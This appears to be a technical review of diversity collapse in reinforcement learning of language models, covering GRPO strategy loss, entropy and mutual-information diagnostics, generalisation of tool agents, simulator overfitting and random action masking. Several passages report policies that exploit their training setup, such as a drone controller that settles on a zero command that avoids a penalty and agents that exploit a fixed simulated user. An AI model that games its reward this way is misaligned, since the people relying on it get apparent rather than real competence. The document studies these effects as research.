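Equation counts cannot establish whether a model has lost an entire way of solving a problem. Huang and colleagues tried to measure this by grouping outputs into strategies according to their gradient inner products, $K_{ij}$, which are positive when rewarding one output also makes the other more likely. Two outputs are neighbours if $K_{ij}$ is positive and

$$\max_k |K_{ik} - K_{jk}| \leq \epsilon \max_{a,b} |K_{ab}|$$

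In words, an update on any third output $k$ must affect both outputs by nearly the same amount. Huang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 and put two outputs in the same strategy if they have exactly the same neighbours. The definition doesn't refer to mathematics, but the resulting groups roughly matched recognisable solution methods.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes: GRPO, GRPO with a KL penalty, GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty (another measure of distance from the reference policy), DAPO, and GSPO, a variant that clips whole outputs instead of tokens. On the 2026 AIME, a competition exam, accuracy rose under all five and later dropped abruptly. Distinct strategies also became increasingly hard to elicit with prompts. This is stronger evidence of loss than a count of spontaneous answers, because a model that stops using a method unprompted might still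 be able to use it when prompted.

Tracking every strategy during training would be expensive, so the paper offers a cheaper signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI):

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} \|v_i\|^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability with respect to the model's logits. The index is about 1 if the gradients in a group are unrelated and reaches its maximum, $G$ (16 in these runs), if they are identical. The alarm threshold was 1.013, three standard deviations above the level in models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index crossed the threshold early in training and rose sharply later, before accuracy fell. The first crossing is therefore an early warning but a poor predictor of when accuracy will fall.

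Huang and colleagues explain the fall with a lower bound on the number of usable strategies:

$$|\mathcal{S}| \geq c\, m\, N^{P-\gamma}$$

$N$ is the number of test questions, $P$ the accuracy, $m$ the smallest number of strategies that any question started with, and $\gamma$ the chance that an answer to one question would also be right for another. Higher accuracy requires more strategies, but training keeps removing them, so accuracy must eventually fall. The constant $c$ is unspecified, so the bound cannot predict how many strategies a particular model needs. The bound is also weak for multiple-choice tests, where many questions share the same answer letter. GPQA, a science test with four options per question, was indeed an exception to the pattern of late collapse.

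An abrupt fall in accuracy could also come from unstable training, and the timing of the index can't rule that out. Testing the paper's remedy, Mesh Learning, gives better evidence. The method supplies four method hints per training problem and penalises strategies that grow faster than the others. With Qwen3-4B it reached 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3% for GRPO, which is 68 correct attempts instead of 52 (30 questions with four attempts each). GRPO with the hints alone stayed at 43.3%, so the gain depended on keeping the strategies in balance.

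In one worked example, the two strategies use the same formula and differ only in the final arithmetic, which is a smaller difference than the word "strategy" suggests. The problem asks for the eighth term of the sequence that begins 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3. The answer is 243/625, and a solver can reach it by cancelling powers of 3 and 5 or by multiplying everything out and simplifying 273375/703125. After Mesh Learning, the model cancelled powers in three of ten samples and multiplied out in the other seven. A collapsed model multiplied out and then wrongly simplified the fraction to 9/25.

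### A drone controller that settled on zero

Narrowing is easier to see when the policy issues commands. In *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence*, Filatov, Fedorov and Filatova (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to fly a simulated quadrotor by writing numerical velocity commands for a control loop running at 25 Hz. The reward had seven terms, including progress towards the target and a penalty for jerky commands.

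Policy entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.03 within 60 training steps. After that, at least 99% of sampled completions began with a zero velocity. The final policy produced the same text at every step of every scenario. The drone did not move in still air or resist the wind, and it completed none of the test flights.

A constant command never incurs the jerk penalty, and Filatov and colleagues suspected that the base model already favoured the digit 0. Three further configurations tested possible causes:

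| Configuration | Entropy late in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward, KL penalty | 0.03 | 0% success |
| No jerk penalty | 0.20–0.33 | Reward fluctuated, no learning |
| No KL penalty | 0.20–0.30 | Reward fluctuated, no learning |
| Five labels instead of numbers | No collapse | 98.6% success after 64 steps, 100% after 256 |

Removing either penalty prevented the entropy collapse, so neither penalty caused it alone. The KL penalty may have contributed by preserving the base model's preferences, which probably included a preference for zero. In both runs, the policy stayed varied but still learned nothing, so higher entropy alone was not enough for learning. The runs lasted only 64 steps, so a slower collapse remains possible.

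Filatov and colleagues conclude that GRPO needs a discrete set of actions in this setting. The last configuration is weak evidence for that, because it changed much more than the format. Each label selected a preset for a conventional feedback controller, which flew the drone, and a hand-written rule took over when the drone got stuck. The same controller, fixed at its wind-resistant preset and with no language model, also succeeded in 100% of flights. Two other language models reached 100% on a subset of 12 scenarios without any training. The experiment shows that a good action set can make the task solvable, but its success rate is not evidence of a varied policy, because a policy that had collapsed completely onto the wind-resistant label could also have scored 100%.

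### Less varied actions after reasoning

The drone model went straight to a command, whereas most agents write some reasoning before they act. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, argue that this order reduces exploration. They trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Averaging entropy over the whole response would mostly measure the reasoning, because the action takes up only a few tokens. They therefore measured action entropy, the average over the $k$ tokens of the action:

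$$H_{\text{action}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, a_{<j})\big)$$

Here $s$ is everything the model has in view before it acts, including any reasoning, and $a_{<j}$ is the part of the action already written. On ALFWorld, action entropy was generally lower with reasoning than without it throughout training. Success rates (in per cent) fit the idea that this restricts learning, at least under GRPO:

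| Training method and model | ALFWorld, reasoning | ALFWorld, no reasoning | WebShop, reasoning | WebShop, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1.5B | 39.7 | 19.9 | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| Imitation, 7B | 63.8 | 46.4 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| GRPO, 1.5B | 72.8 | 83.6 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, 7B | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.1 | 72.9 |
| PPO, 1.5B | 64.6 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| PPO, 7B | 80.4 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 67.4 |

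Reasoning helped the models that learned by imitation but hurt those trained with GRPO, and the results for PPO were mixed.

Low action entropy after reasoning does not prove that the agent tries fewer actions, though. For observation $O$, reasoning $T$ and action $A$,

$$H(A \mid O) = H(A \mid O, T) + I(A; T \mid O)$$

The last term is the variety that enters through the reasoning. Suppose an agent decides in its reasoning to search the kitchen half the time and the bedroom the other half, and always acts on that decision. Its actions have one bit of entropy overall, but zero once the reasoning is given. Measuring exploration properly therefore requires sampling many complete responses to the same observation and counting how often each action occurs.

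Another possible explanation for the GRPO results is that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so without reasoning the action makes up a larger share of each update. Zhang and Zhang did find that training in two stages, with the action first and then with reasoning first, raised the 1.5B model's success on ALFWorld from 73% to 83%. The first stage also used a higher sampling temperature for key action tokens, but the model still reached 81% without that change.

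### Specialisation or collapse?

An orchestrator that uses one worker more and more may be collapsing, or it may have learned which worker is better. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to split tasks into stages and assign the pieces to two workers, one weak and cheap, the other stronger and more expensive. During training, the cheap worker's share of the calls rose on MATH500 (mathematics) and on GAIA (research questions), but it fell on ALFWorld:

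| Benchmark | Cheap worker, start | Cheap worker, end | Entropy, start (bits) | Entropy, end (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59% | 75% | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| GAIA | 62% | 77% | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| ALFWorld | 55% | 32% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Entropy, calculated from the reported shares, falls on all three benchmarks, which on its own would suggest that the policy narrows on each. But a policy that was simply collapsing onto a single worker would probably shift towards the same worker on all three.

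Mutual information distinguishes specialisation from a uniform shift towards one worker. With benchmarks weighted equally, the average entropy within a benchmark fell from 0.98 to 0.83 bits, while the mutual information between benchmark and worker rose from 0.002 to 0.13 bits. If the orchestrator had instead moved to 75% cheap calls on every benchmark, the entropy would have fallen to almost the same level, 0.81 bits, but the mutual information would have been zero. The orchestrator therefore specialised, with its choice of worker depending more on the task than before.

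This counterexample is useful but limited. There were only two workers, and the reward favoured low cost, which by itself pushes the orchestrator towards the cheaper one. The shares also don't show whether the orchestrator picked the right worker for individual questions within a benchmark. Finally, Liu and colleagues branched rollouts at intermediate decisions and compared the alternatives from the same starting point, which plain GRPO does not do, so both workers may have been tested more fairly than they would be in ordinary training.

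### Varied text that ignores the input

Mutual information also exposes a failure in the opposite direction, where entropy looks healthy and the policy is not. Wang and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| | Depends on the input | Ignores the input |
|---|---|---|
| **Varied for each input** | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| **Nearly fixed for each input** | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

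The drone policy belongs in the bottom right corner, and its collapse was visible as a fall in entropy. Falling entropy does not reveal template collapse. For example, suppose a model has to choose left for one puzzle and right for another. If it writes one of four stock phrases at random for both, its entropy for each puzzle is 2 bits, but the mutual information between puzzle and answer is zero. A model that always answers both puzzles correctly has zero entropy for each puzzle and 1 bit of mutual information, so entropy alone would wrongly rank it below the first model.

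Besides the test that matches reasoning to its prompt, Wang and colleagues use a continuous estimate of mutual information, averaged over all the reasoning in a batch of $P$ prompts. For reasoning $Z_i$, written in response to prompt $X_i$, the contribution is

$$\frac{1}{|Z_i|}\left[\log p(Z_i \mid X_i) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(Z_i \mid X_j)\right]$$

where $|Z_i|$ is the number of tokens. If the text would be equally likely after any prompt, the two terms cancel. In runs with Qwen2.5-3B, the dependence on the input fell first, while entropy stayed high, and task success fell later.

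Their explanation starts with groups whose rollouts earn similar rewards. The part of the gradient that comes from the reward, $g_{\text{task}}$, has an upper limit that shrinks with the variance of the rewards:

$$\|g_{\text{task}}\| \leq C\sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid X)}$$

The KL penalty and any entropy bonus act with about the same strength on every prompt. In a zero-advantage group, they are the only terms left in the update. An entropy bonus can then make the text more varied but no more relevant, which will still make the entropy plot look better. The derivation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which scales up small reward differences. But Wang and colleagues measured the gradients under GRPO and found that the reward part still grew with reward variance.

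A controlled comparison supports the account. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance, split them into quarters, and trained one model on each. Task performance and mutual information both declined steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. Changing the strength of the KL penalty or the entropy bonus affected entropy more than mutual information and rarely produced a clear gain in performance.

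Mutual information is also an incomplete measure of quality. Its correlation with final performance was only moderate, and a model could probably raise it by repeating details of the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues also note in *RAGEN-v2*, an earlier version of the paper, that all their experiments involved a single agent, so they don't show how template collapse behaves in systems with several models. An engineer could adapt the test to an orchestrator by checking how well one can identify the task from the instructions it gives and the workers it chooses.

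## Does the loss of diversity harm generalisation?

Reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model solves when it gets hundreds of attempts at each, but much of this loss comes late in training, after single-attempt accuracy has levelled off. There is less evidence of harm on new tasks. Under most of the changes tested, tool-using agents trained with GRPO kept more of their accuracy than agents trained by imitation, although they coped worse with reworded questions. When a favoured action becomes unavailable, a narrow policy can fail completely or perform almost as well as before, depending on whether the agent notices and has learned a good alternative.

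### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them at large $k$. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that the training does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model could already do.

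Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute that inference. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Their argument depends on saturation. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the problem contributes $1-(1-p)^k$ to pass@k, and a small increase in $p$ raises this contribution at the rate

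$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

A problem is saturated when this rate is close to zero. At $p = 1/8$, pass@256 is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1, so further training on the problem can barely improve it. Such training can still concentrate the policy on fewer solutions, and Chen and colleagues call these updates overtraining. With eight rollouts per problem, they treat a single correct one as a sign of saturation. By that standard, most updates are overtraining for pass@256 from the first epoch.

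One success in eight is weaker evidence than this suggests. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% on a problem occasionally produces a correct rollout, but its pass@256 is only 23%. The opposite error is more common. At a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct rollout, although 256 attempts would almost certainly solve the problem. Problems with no observed success therefore include both unsolved problems and ones the model can already solve occasionally.

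Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, without a KL penalty. Between epochs 5 and 20, average single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then trained separate models on problems with zero, one, four or eight correct rollouts out of eight. Training only on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct rollouts lowered it, and the decline tended to grow with the number of correct rollouts.

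Plain GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is wrong, so Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a negative signal even in those groups. This can make unsampled correct answers more likely. However, groups with no successes contain only punishment and groups with eight successes contain only reward, so the result may be due as much to the sign of the updates as to saturation.

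### Bayesian Boundary Gating

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much an update could still raise pass@k. The success rate is unknown, so BBG starts by treating all rates as equally likely and revises this after observing $m$ successes in $n$ rollouts:

$$u(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[k(1-p)^{k-1}\right], \qquad p \sim \text{Beta}(m+1,\ n-m+1)$$

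The main experiments used $k = 16$ and $n = 8$. The weight is 6.0 for a problem with no successes, 2.1 for one success, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. BBG skips problems with four or more successes. The starting assumption is optimistic, since it implies that a problem with no success in eight attempts has a 97% chance of being solved in 256. But BBG depends only on the relative weights, which still favour the hardest problems.

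Chen and colleagues added BBG to W-RF, a training method that gives correct answers only 0.3 times their usual weight. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in per cent:

| Benchmark | Base model | W-RF, 20 epochs | W-RF, 5 epochs | BBG, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
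| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain in pass@1 without losing coverage, but the evidence that it expanded coverage is weak. On the first three benchmarks, its pass@256 is within 0.4 points of the base model's. Chen and colleagues report two pass@256 scores for W-RF on OlympiadBench, 74.6 and 73.7, so differences this small mean little. The ten-point gain on AIME comes from a single training run and amounts to three problems out of 30.

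Stopping W-RF after five epochs achieved much of the same benefit with a quarter of the training. BBG was also less accurate than GRPO on a single attempt, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 and 9.9% on AIME, compared with 77.5% and 10.8% for GRPO. A developer who needs only one answer may therefore prefer GRPO.

### Is lost coverage lost ability?

A model whose pass@256 has fallen may still solve some problems that the base model could not. Chen and colleagues tracked 976 problems from the three benchmarks other than MATH-500 during ordinary training. The base model had failed on 265 of them in 256 attempts. The trained model solved 70 of these at least once at epoch 2, but only 38 at epoch 20. By then it also failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. The net loss was 114 problems, or 11.7% of the 976.

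Some of these changes are luck. If a problem's success rate has not changed and the two sets of 256 samples contain $c$ correct answers in total, the chance that all of them fall in the later set is

$$\binom{256}{c} \bigg/ \binom{512}{c}$$

This is 50% for one correct answer and 3% for five. Only three of the 38 gains at epoch 20 had five or more correct answers, while 32 of the 152 losses were problems on which the base model had at least five. The losses are therefore much better established than the gains.

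A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Training may have made some rare solutions more common and some common ones rare, without creating or erasing any. All models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and the trained model might recover some answers at a higher one. But Huang and colleagues found that strategies became harder to elicit even with prompts, so in some cases sampling probably doesn't fully explain the loss.

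Chen and colleagues are right that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 fell. But their evidence for new abilities is weaker than their evidence that long training makes existing ones harder to elicit. That loss matters most when a program can check many attempts and pick out a correct one, as unit tests do for code. A user who reads a single answer benefits from the higher pass@1 and may never notice the loss.

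### New tasks and reworded questions

MATH problems and olympiad problems are still similar tasks. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes with agents that look up places in Beijing using 12 tools. The tools convert between names, phone numbers and coordinates, and calculate distances and ticket prices. The researchers trained two agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and the other with GRPO. They then changed the questions or the tools and measured accuracy on 880 test tasks.

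The table shows results from the final checkpoints, and the brackets give the share of its original accuracy that each agent kept. For the two renaming tests, Lv and colleagues changed one tool at a time, and the figures are averages over three tools.

| Change | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Tool name replaced by a synonym | 78.5% (95%) | 90.3% (99%) |
| Tool name replaced by a random code | 65.2% (79%) | 86.0% (94%) |
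| Same structure, medical setting | 59.2% (72%) | 87.8% (96%) |
| Question reworded | 78.3% (95%) | 74.8% (82%) |
| Question buried in irrelevant text | 75.2% (91%) | 61.0% (67%) |
| Order of tool steps reversed | 39.7% (48%) | 43.6% (48%) |

These results contradict the simple view that reinforcement learning makes agents brittle. The GRPO agent kept nearly all its accuracy when a tool had a meaningless name, and also when the task changed from looking up addresses to medical registration. Lv and colleagues suggest that the supervised agent memorised tool names, whereas the GRPO agent learned to read the tools' descriptions.

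However, the GRPO agent did worse than the supervised one, even in absolute terms, when people phrased questions indirectly or surrounded them with small talk. Both agents also lost about half their accuracy when a tool that used to come first was changed to depend on the output of one that used to come later. They had apparently learned a fixed order of steps and often kept to it even though the documentation described the new order.

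The percentages in brackets can mislead, because an agent's score can't fall as far if it starts low. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) gives an example using simulated users who vary in how well they explain what they want. When a weak user replaced a strong one, the scores of agents trained with weak users fell less, but only because they had started lower. These agents scored no better with the weak user than the other agents did.

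The same caution applies when comparing stages of GRPO training. When the question was buried in irrelevant text, the agent kept 72% of its usual accuracy at step 40 and 67% at step 280, but its accuracy on this test rose from 38.9% to 61.0%. In the reversed-order test, the share it kept fell from 69% to 48%, while its accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.6%. Further training widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, but the later agent was more accurate in both.

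These results don't isolate the effect of narrowing, because Lv and colleagues did not measure the diversity of either policy and the two training methods differ in many other ways. They also tested at temperature 0, where an agent always writes its most probable next token. A policy that gives a tool a probability of 0.51 will then usually make the same call as one that gives it 0.99.

### Training against one simulated user

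An agent can also become narrow because its training environment is narrow. Developers often train conversational agents with another language model in the role of the user. The simulated user keeps responding in much the same way, so the agent learns strategies that exploit those responses. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) call this simulator collapse in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, and they found that such agents transfer poorly to other simulators and to real users.

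If a simulated customer always supplies an order number when the agent asks for "details", the agent earns its reward without learning to ask a clearer question or search by name and date. It is then unprepared for a real customer who has lost the number. Sampling more rollouts would not help, because the simulated customer behaves the same way in every one.

Simulated users tend to be uniform. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reviews evaluations in which instruction-tuned models kept using the same assistant-like language when playing users, even with a persona.

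*LOGIGEN* (2026) tests fairly directly whether variety helps. It used the same model as the simulated user in two training runs, once at temperature 0.1, which makes replies nearly deterministic, and once at 1.0, which makes them more varied. At 0.1, the training reward kept improving while the agent's real competence declined, but performance did not decline at 1.0.

*MIMESIS* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 as the training user with a 9-billion-parameter model built to simulate users. The agent's average score across nine user models absent from training rose from 26.1 to 29.5, and its score improved with each of the nine. The choice of simulator therefore affects transfer, but the new simulator may have helped because it was more realistic, not more varied. A single simulator can be enough if it closely resembles people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM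 Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment with the cooperative game Overcooked, in which an agent trained with an imitation of human players could coordinate with real ones.

The simulator used for testing also affects the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* that agents' success rates on a set of retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. A drop on one new simulator is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, while a consistent change across nine simulators is much stronger evidence. An orchestrator trained with one fixed set of workers could similarly overfit to them and perform worse when they change.

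### When a favoured action disappears

Lv and colleagues also made individual tools unusable while providing another tool that did the same job. These figures are again averages over three tools, with the share of the original accuracy in brackets:

| What happened to the usual tool | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Its description ruled out the old use | 49.8% (61%) | 68.7% (75%) |
| It returned nothing | 55.2% (67%) | 62.5% (68%) |
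| It returned an error | 55.3% (67%) | 67.7% (74%) |
| It returned an error that named the replacement | 57.3% (70%) | 89.1% (98%) |

The GRPO agent recovered almost completely when the error message named the replacement tool. Without that hint, it lost about a quarter of its accuracy, even though the replacement was available and documented. The supervised agent gained little from the hint and often continued as if the failed call had worked.

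Lv and colleagues also scored how quickly an agent stopped calling a broken tool. The score is $e^{-(n-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of invalid attempts, so one attempt scores 1 and two score 0.37. When the tool returned an error without naming a replacement, the untrained model averaged 0.57, the GRPO agent 0.49 at step 80 and 0.37 at step 280, and the supervised agent 0.08. The GRPO agent was far more accurate than the untrained model, but slower to stop calling its usual tool when that tool broke. This is the study's closest evidence that reinforcement learning produced a harmful habit.

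### A theorem about the worst case

Lochab and colleagues prove that a uniform policy is the safest choice if some correct outputs might stop working. Suppose there are $m$ correct outputs, and an adversary who knows the policy disables up to $s$ of them. The aim is to keep as much probability as possible on those that still work:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{|S| \leq s}\ \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+ \setminus S} \pi(y)$$

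Here $S$ is the set that the adversary disables, and $\mathcal{Y}^+$ is again the set of correct outputs. The adversary will remove the $s$ most probable outputs, which together hold at least $s/m$ of the probability. Only a uniform policy holds them to exactly that share, so it keeps $1 - s/m$ in the worst case and every other policy keeps less. (This requires $s$ to be at least 1 and smaller than $m$.)

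With three correct outputs, the probability that remains is:

| Policy | Worst loss of one output | Worst loss of two outputs | Average after losing one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 50% | 20% | 66.7% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2% | 1% | 66.7% |

The last column, which is not part of the theorem, shows a limit on what the theorem can justify. If each output is equally likely to fail, every policy keeps the same amount on average. The narrow policy usually loses almost nothing and occasionally loses nearly everything, while the uniform policy always loses a third. Diversity therefore protects against the worst case here without raising the average. It would raise the average if the favoured output were especially likely to fail, for instance because heavy use overloads a popular tool.

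The theorem also counts any probability on a disabled output as failure, but a real agent can often detect that a tool is missing and choose from the rest. Suppose a narrow policy gives three good tools probabilities of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.01, and a bad tool 0.02. If the first tool disappears and the agent rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, it picks a good tool 60% of the time, compared with 3% by the theorem's count. A broader policy, with 0.40, 0.30 and 0.28 on the good tools and 0.02 on the bad one, would pick a good tool 97% of the time. Breadth still helps, but the success rate depends on how much probability the policy gives the remaining good tools relative to the bad one.

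### When concentration costs nothing

The theorem assumes that all correct outputs are equally good, but real actions differ in quality. If one action is always available and best in every situation, a policy performs best by always choosing it. For example, Filatov and colleagues' drone did not need to vary its choices because one fixed preset was enough for every flight.

Always choosing the best action can be worse than varying the choice if the best action is sometimes unavailable. Suppose tool A succeeds 90% of the time when it is available, tools B and C succeed 60% of the time, and A is unavailable with probability $q$. An agent that always calls A succeeds with probability $0.9(1-q)$. An agent that chooses uniformly and cannot tell when A is down succeeds with probability $0.7 - 0.3q$. The uniform agent is better only if A is down more than a third of the time. When A is always available,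 the uniform agent's success rate is 20 percentage points lower.

A third agent does better than both if A is sometimes unavailable. It calls A when it can and B otherwise, and succeeds with probability $0.9(1-q) + 0.6q$. In normal use its policy looks completely collapsed, because it always calls A. It can still succeed without A because it has learned how to use B, and it can learn that only if it calls B often enough during training.

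## How does random masking work, and when can it fail?

Random masking trains a policy on actions it would otherwise neglect. When the mask removes the action the policy uses most, every rollout has to use something else. The outcome depends on how the trainer computes probabilities under the mask and on whether the policy's input shows which actions are masked.

### The procedure

For a policy that chooses among $n$ actions, such as tools or worker models, one training step works as follows:

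1. For each prompt, the trainer draws $k$ of the $n$ actions at random. This set is the action mask, $M$.
2. The trainer lists the available actions in the prompt, blocks the others during sampling, or does both.
3. The policy samples the whole group of rollouts under $M$.
4. The trainer scores the rollouts and updates the policy as in ordinary GRPO, except that it uses the probabilities that apply under $M$.

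Each prompt gets a new mask, and all $n$ actions are available during evaluation. Nielsen and colleagues used this scheme to prepare the Conductor for different pools of workers. For each question, they drew $k$ of the $n$ workers and changed the Conductor's instructions to match.

All rollouts in a group need the same mask because each rollout's advantage is measured against the group's average reward. Suppose action A earns a reward of 1.0, B earns 0.6 and C earns 0.2. In a group of eight rollouts, four can use A and do so, while the other four can use only B or C and all pick B. The mean reward is 0.8, so the rollouts that picked B get negative advantages and the update makes B less likely, even though it was their best available action. If all eight had been limited to B and C and had picked B, their advantages would have been zero and B would have kept its probability. Such errors largely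 cancel over many groups, but they add noise unrelated to the policy's choices.

The probability ratios in the GRPO objective need similar care. Under a mask, the policy samples from a rescaled distribution:

$$\pi_M(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{b \in M} \pi(b)} \quad \text{for } a \in M, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The ratio for a sampled action must be the current $\pi_M(a)$ divided by the old $\pi_M(a)$. If a policy has probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 and the mask removes the first action, the sampler picks each of the others a third of the time. If the trainer omits the mask when it computes the current probability, it gets 0.01 for the sampled action, and the ratio starts at 0.03 instead of 1. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, a rollout with a positive advantage would then contribute only 3% of its proper gradient, and one with a negative advantage would contribute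 nothing.

The same problem arises with top-p sampling, which blocks the least likely tokens at each step. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on an open-weight language model, the mismatch between the two sets of allowed tokens destabilises training. The developers store each mask during sampling and apply it again when they compute the current policy's probabilities. When the mask is a list in the prompt, the equivalent rule is to compute both probabilities from the prompt used during sampling.

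### Masks on probabilities and masks in prompts

A program can enforce a mask by replacing the logits of the withheld actions with a large negative number before the softmax, which leaves the policy practically no chance of choosing them. This is easy when each output of the network corresponds to one action, but a language model writes an action over several tokens. To withhold a tool called `search_web` but keep `search_files`, the program has to wait until the two names diverge and then block only the tokens that lead to `search_web`. If nothing in the prompt mentions the mask, the model may also generate hundreds of tokens planning a web search before it reaches the blocked name, and the rollout then contains reasoning for one action and a call to another.

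The alternative is to write the mask in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues did this for chess and defined it formally by making the mask part of the state. If $s$ is the situation and $R(s,a)$ the usual reward for an action, the reward becomes

$$\tilde R(s, M, a) = \begin{cases} R(s,a) & \text{if } a \in M \\ -\text{penalty} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the rollout ends if the model picks an action outside the mask. A finite penalty discourages such choices, and in the limit of an infinite penalty the best policy never makes them. Each mask gives a different prompt with its own group, and the model samples from its ordinary distribution for that prompt, so the ratios need no special correction.

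But a model can ignore a list in its prompt. If the policy favors the missing tool so strongly that all eight rollouts call it, they all get the same penalty and form a zero-advantage group. Listing the available actions and blocking the others would avoid both this problem and the mismatched reasoning, but it would take more engineering.

### From illegal moves to random masks

Developers of game-playing agents use masks to enforce rules. In the video game Dota 2, one agent had 1,837,080 actions, most of them invalid at any given moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows how such a mask changes the gradient. In its example, four actions have equal logits, and the policy samples the first and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient on the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the third action is invalid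 and masked, the gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The masked action's logit does not change, and the result is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy.

They also trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, using PPO. An agent first had to select a unit, and a random selection was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.3% on the largest. The table gives the average return at the end of training:

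| Map | Mask | Penalty for invalid actions, best of four settings | Mask in sampling only | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. The agents in the fourth column sampled actions under the mask but computed their updates without it. They scored well, but their policies changed much more abruptly between updates than with consistent masking. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for consistent masking. So an inconsistent mask does not always ruin training, at least on a simple task.

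All these masks encode rules that the programmer already knows. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies the case where checking an action takes a lot of computation and the agent must learn the mask by trying actions. For example, an engineer may have to simulate a building design to find out whether it is allowed.

Random masks have a different origin, in problems where the environment makes actions unavailable, such as when an advertising campaign runs out of budget or a road closes. In *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) proved that an optimal policy for such problems needs only a fixed ranking of the actions in each state, from which it takes the highest-ranked action available. The ranking can stay fixed because an action's value depends on what happens after it, and this does not depend on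 which other actions were available when the agent chose it.

The theorem implies that if A is strictly the best action, the optimal policy under random masking is the agent described earlier, which calls A whenever it can. Masking can train the policy to act without A, but it doesn't reward it for varying its choices when A is available.

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available*, derived policy gradients for the same setting. The policy takes the available set into account, and for a single decision the training objective is its reward averaged over the random sets:

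$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\sum_{a \in M} \pi_\theta(a \mid s, M)\, R(s,a)\Big]$$

Under standard smoothness conditions and a suitably shrinking learning rate, the gradient of this objective converges to zero, so training settles, though possibly at a local optimum. This guarantee applies to average performance over the masks used in training. If every mask has $k < n$ actions, the guarantee does not cover performance with the full action set.

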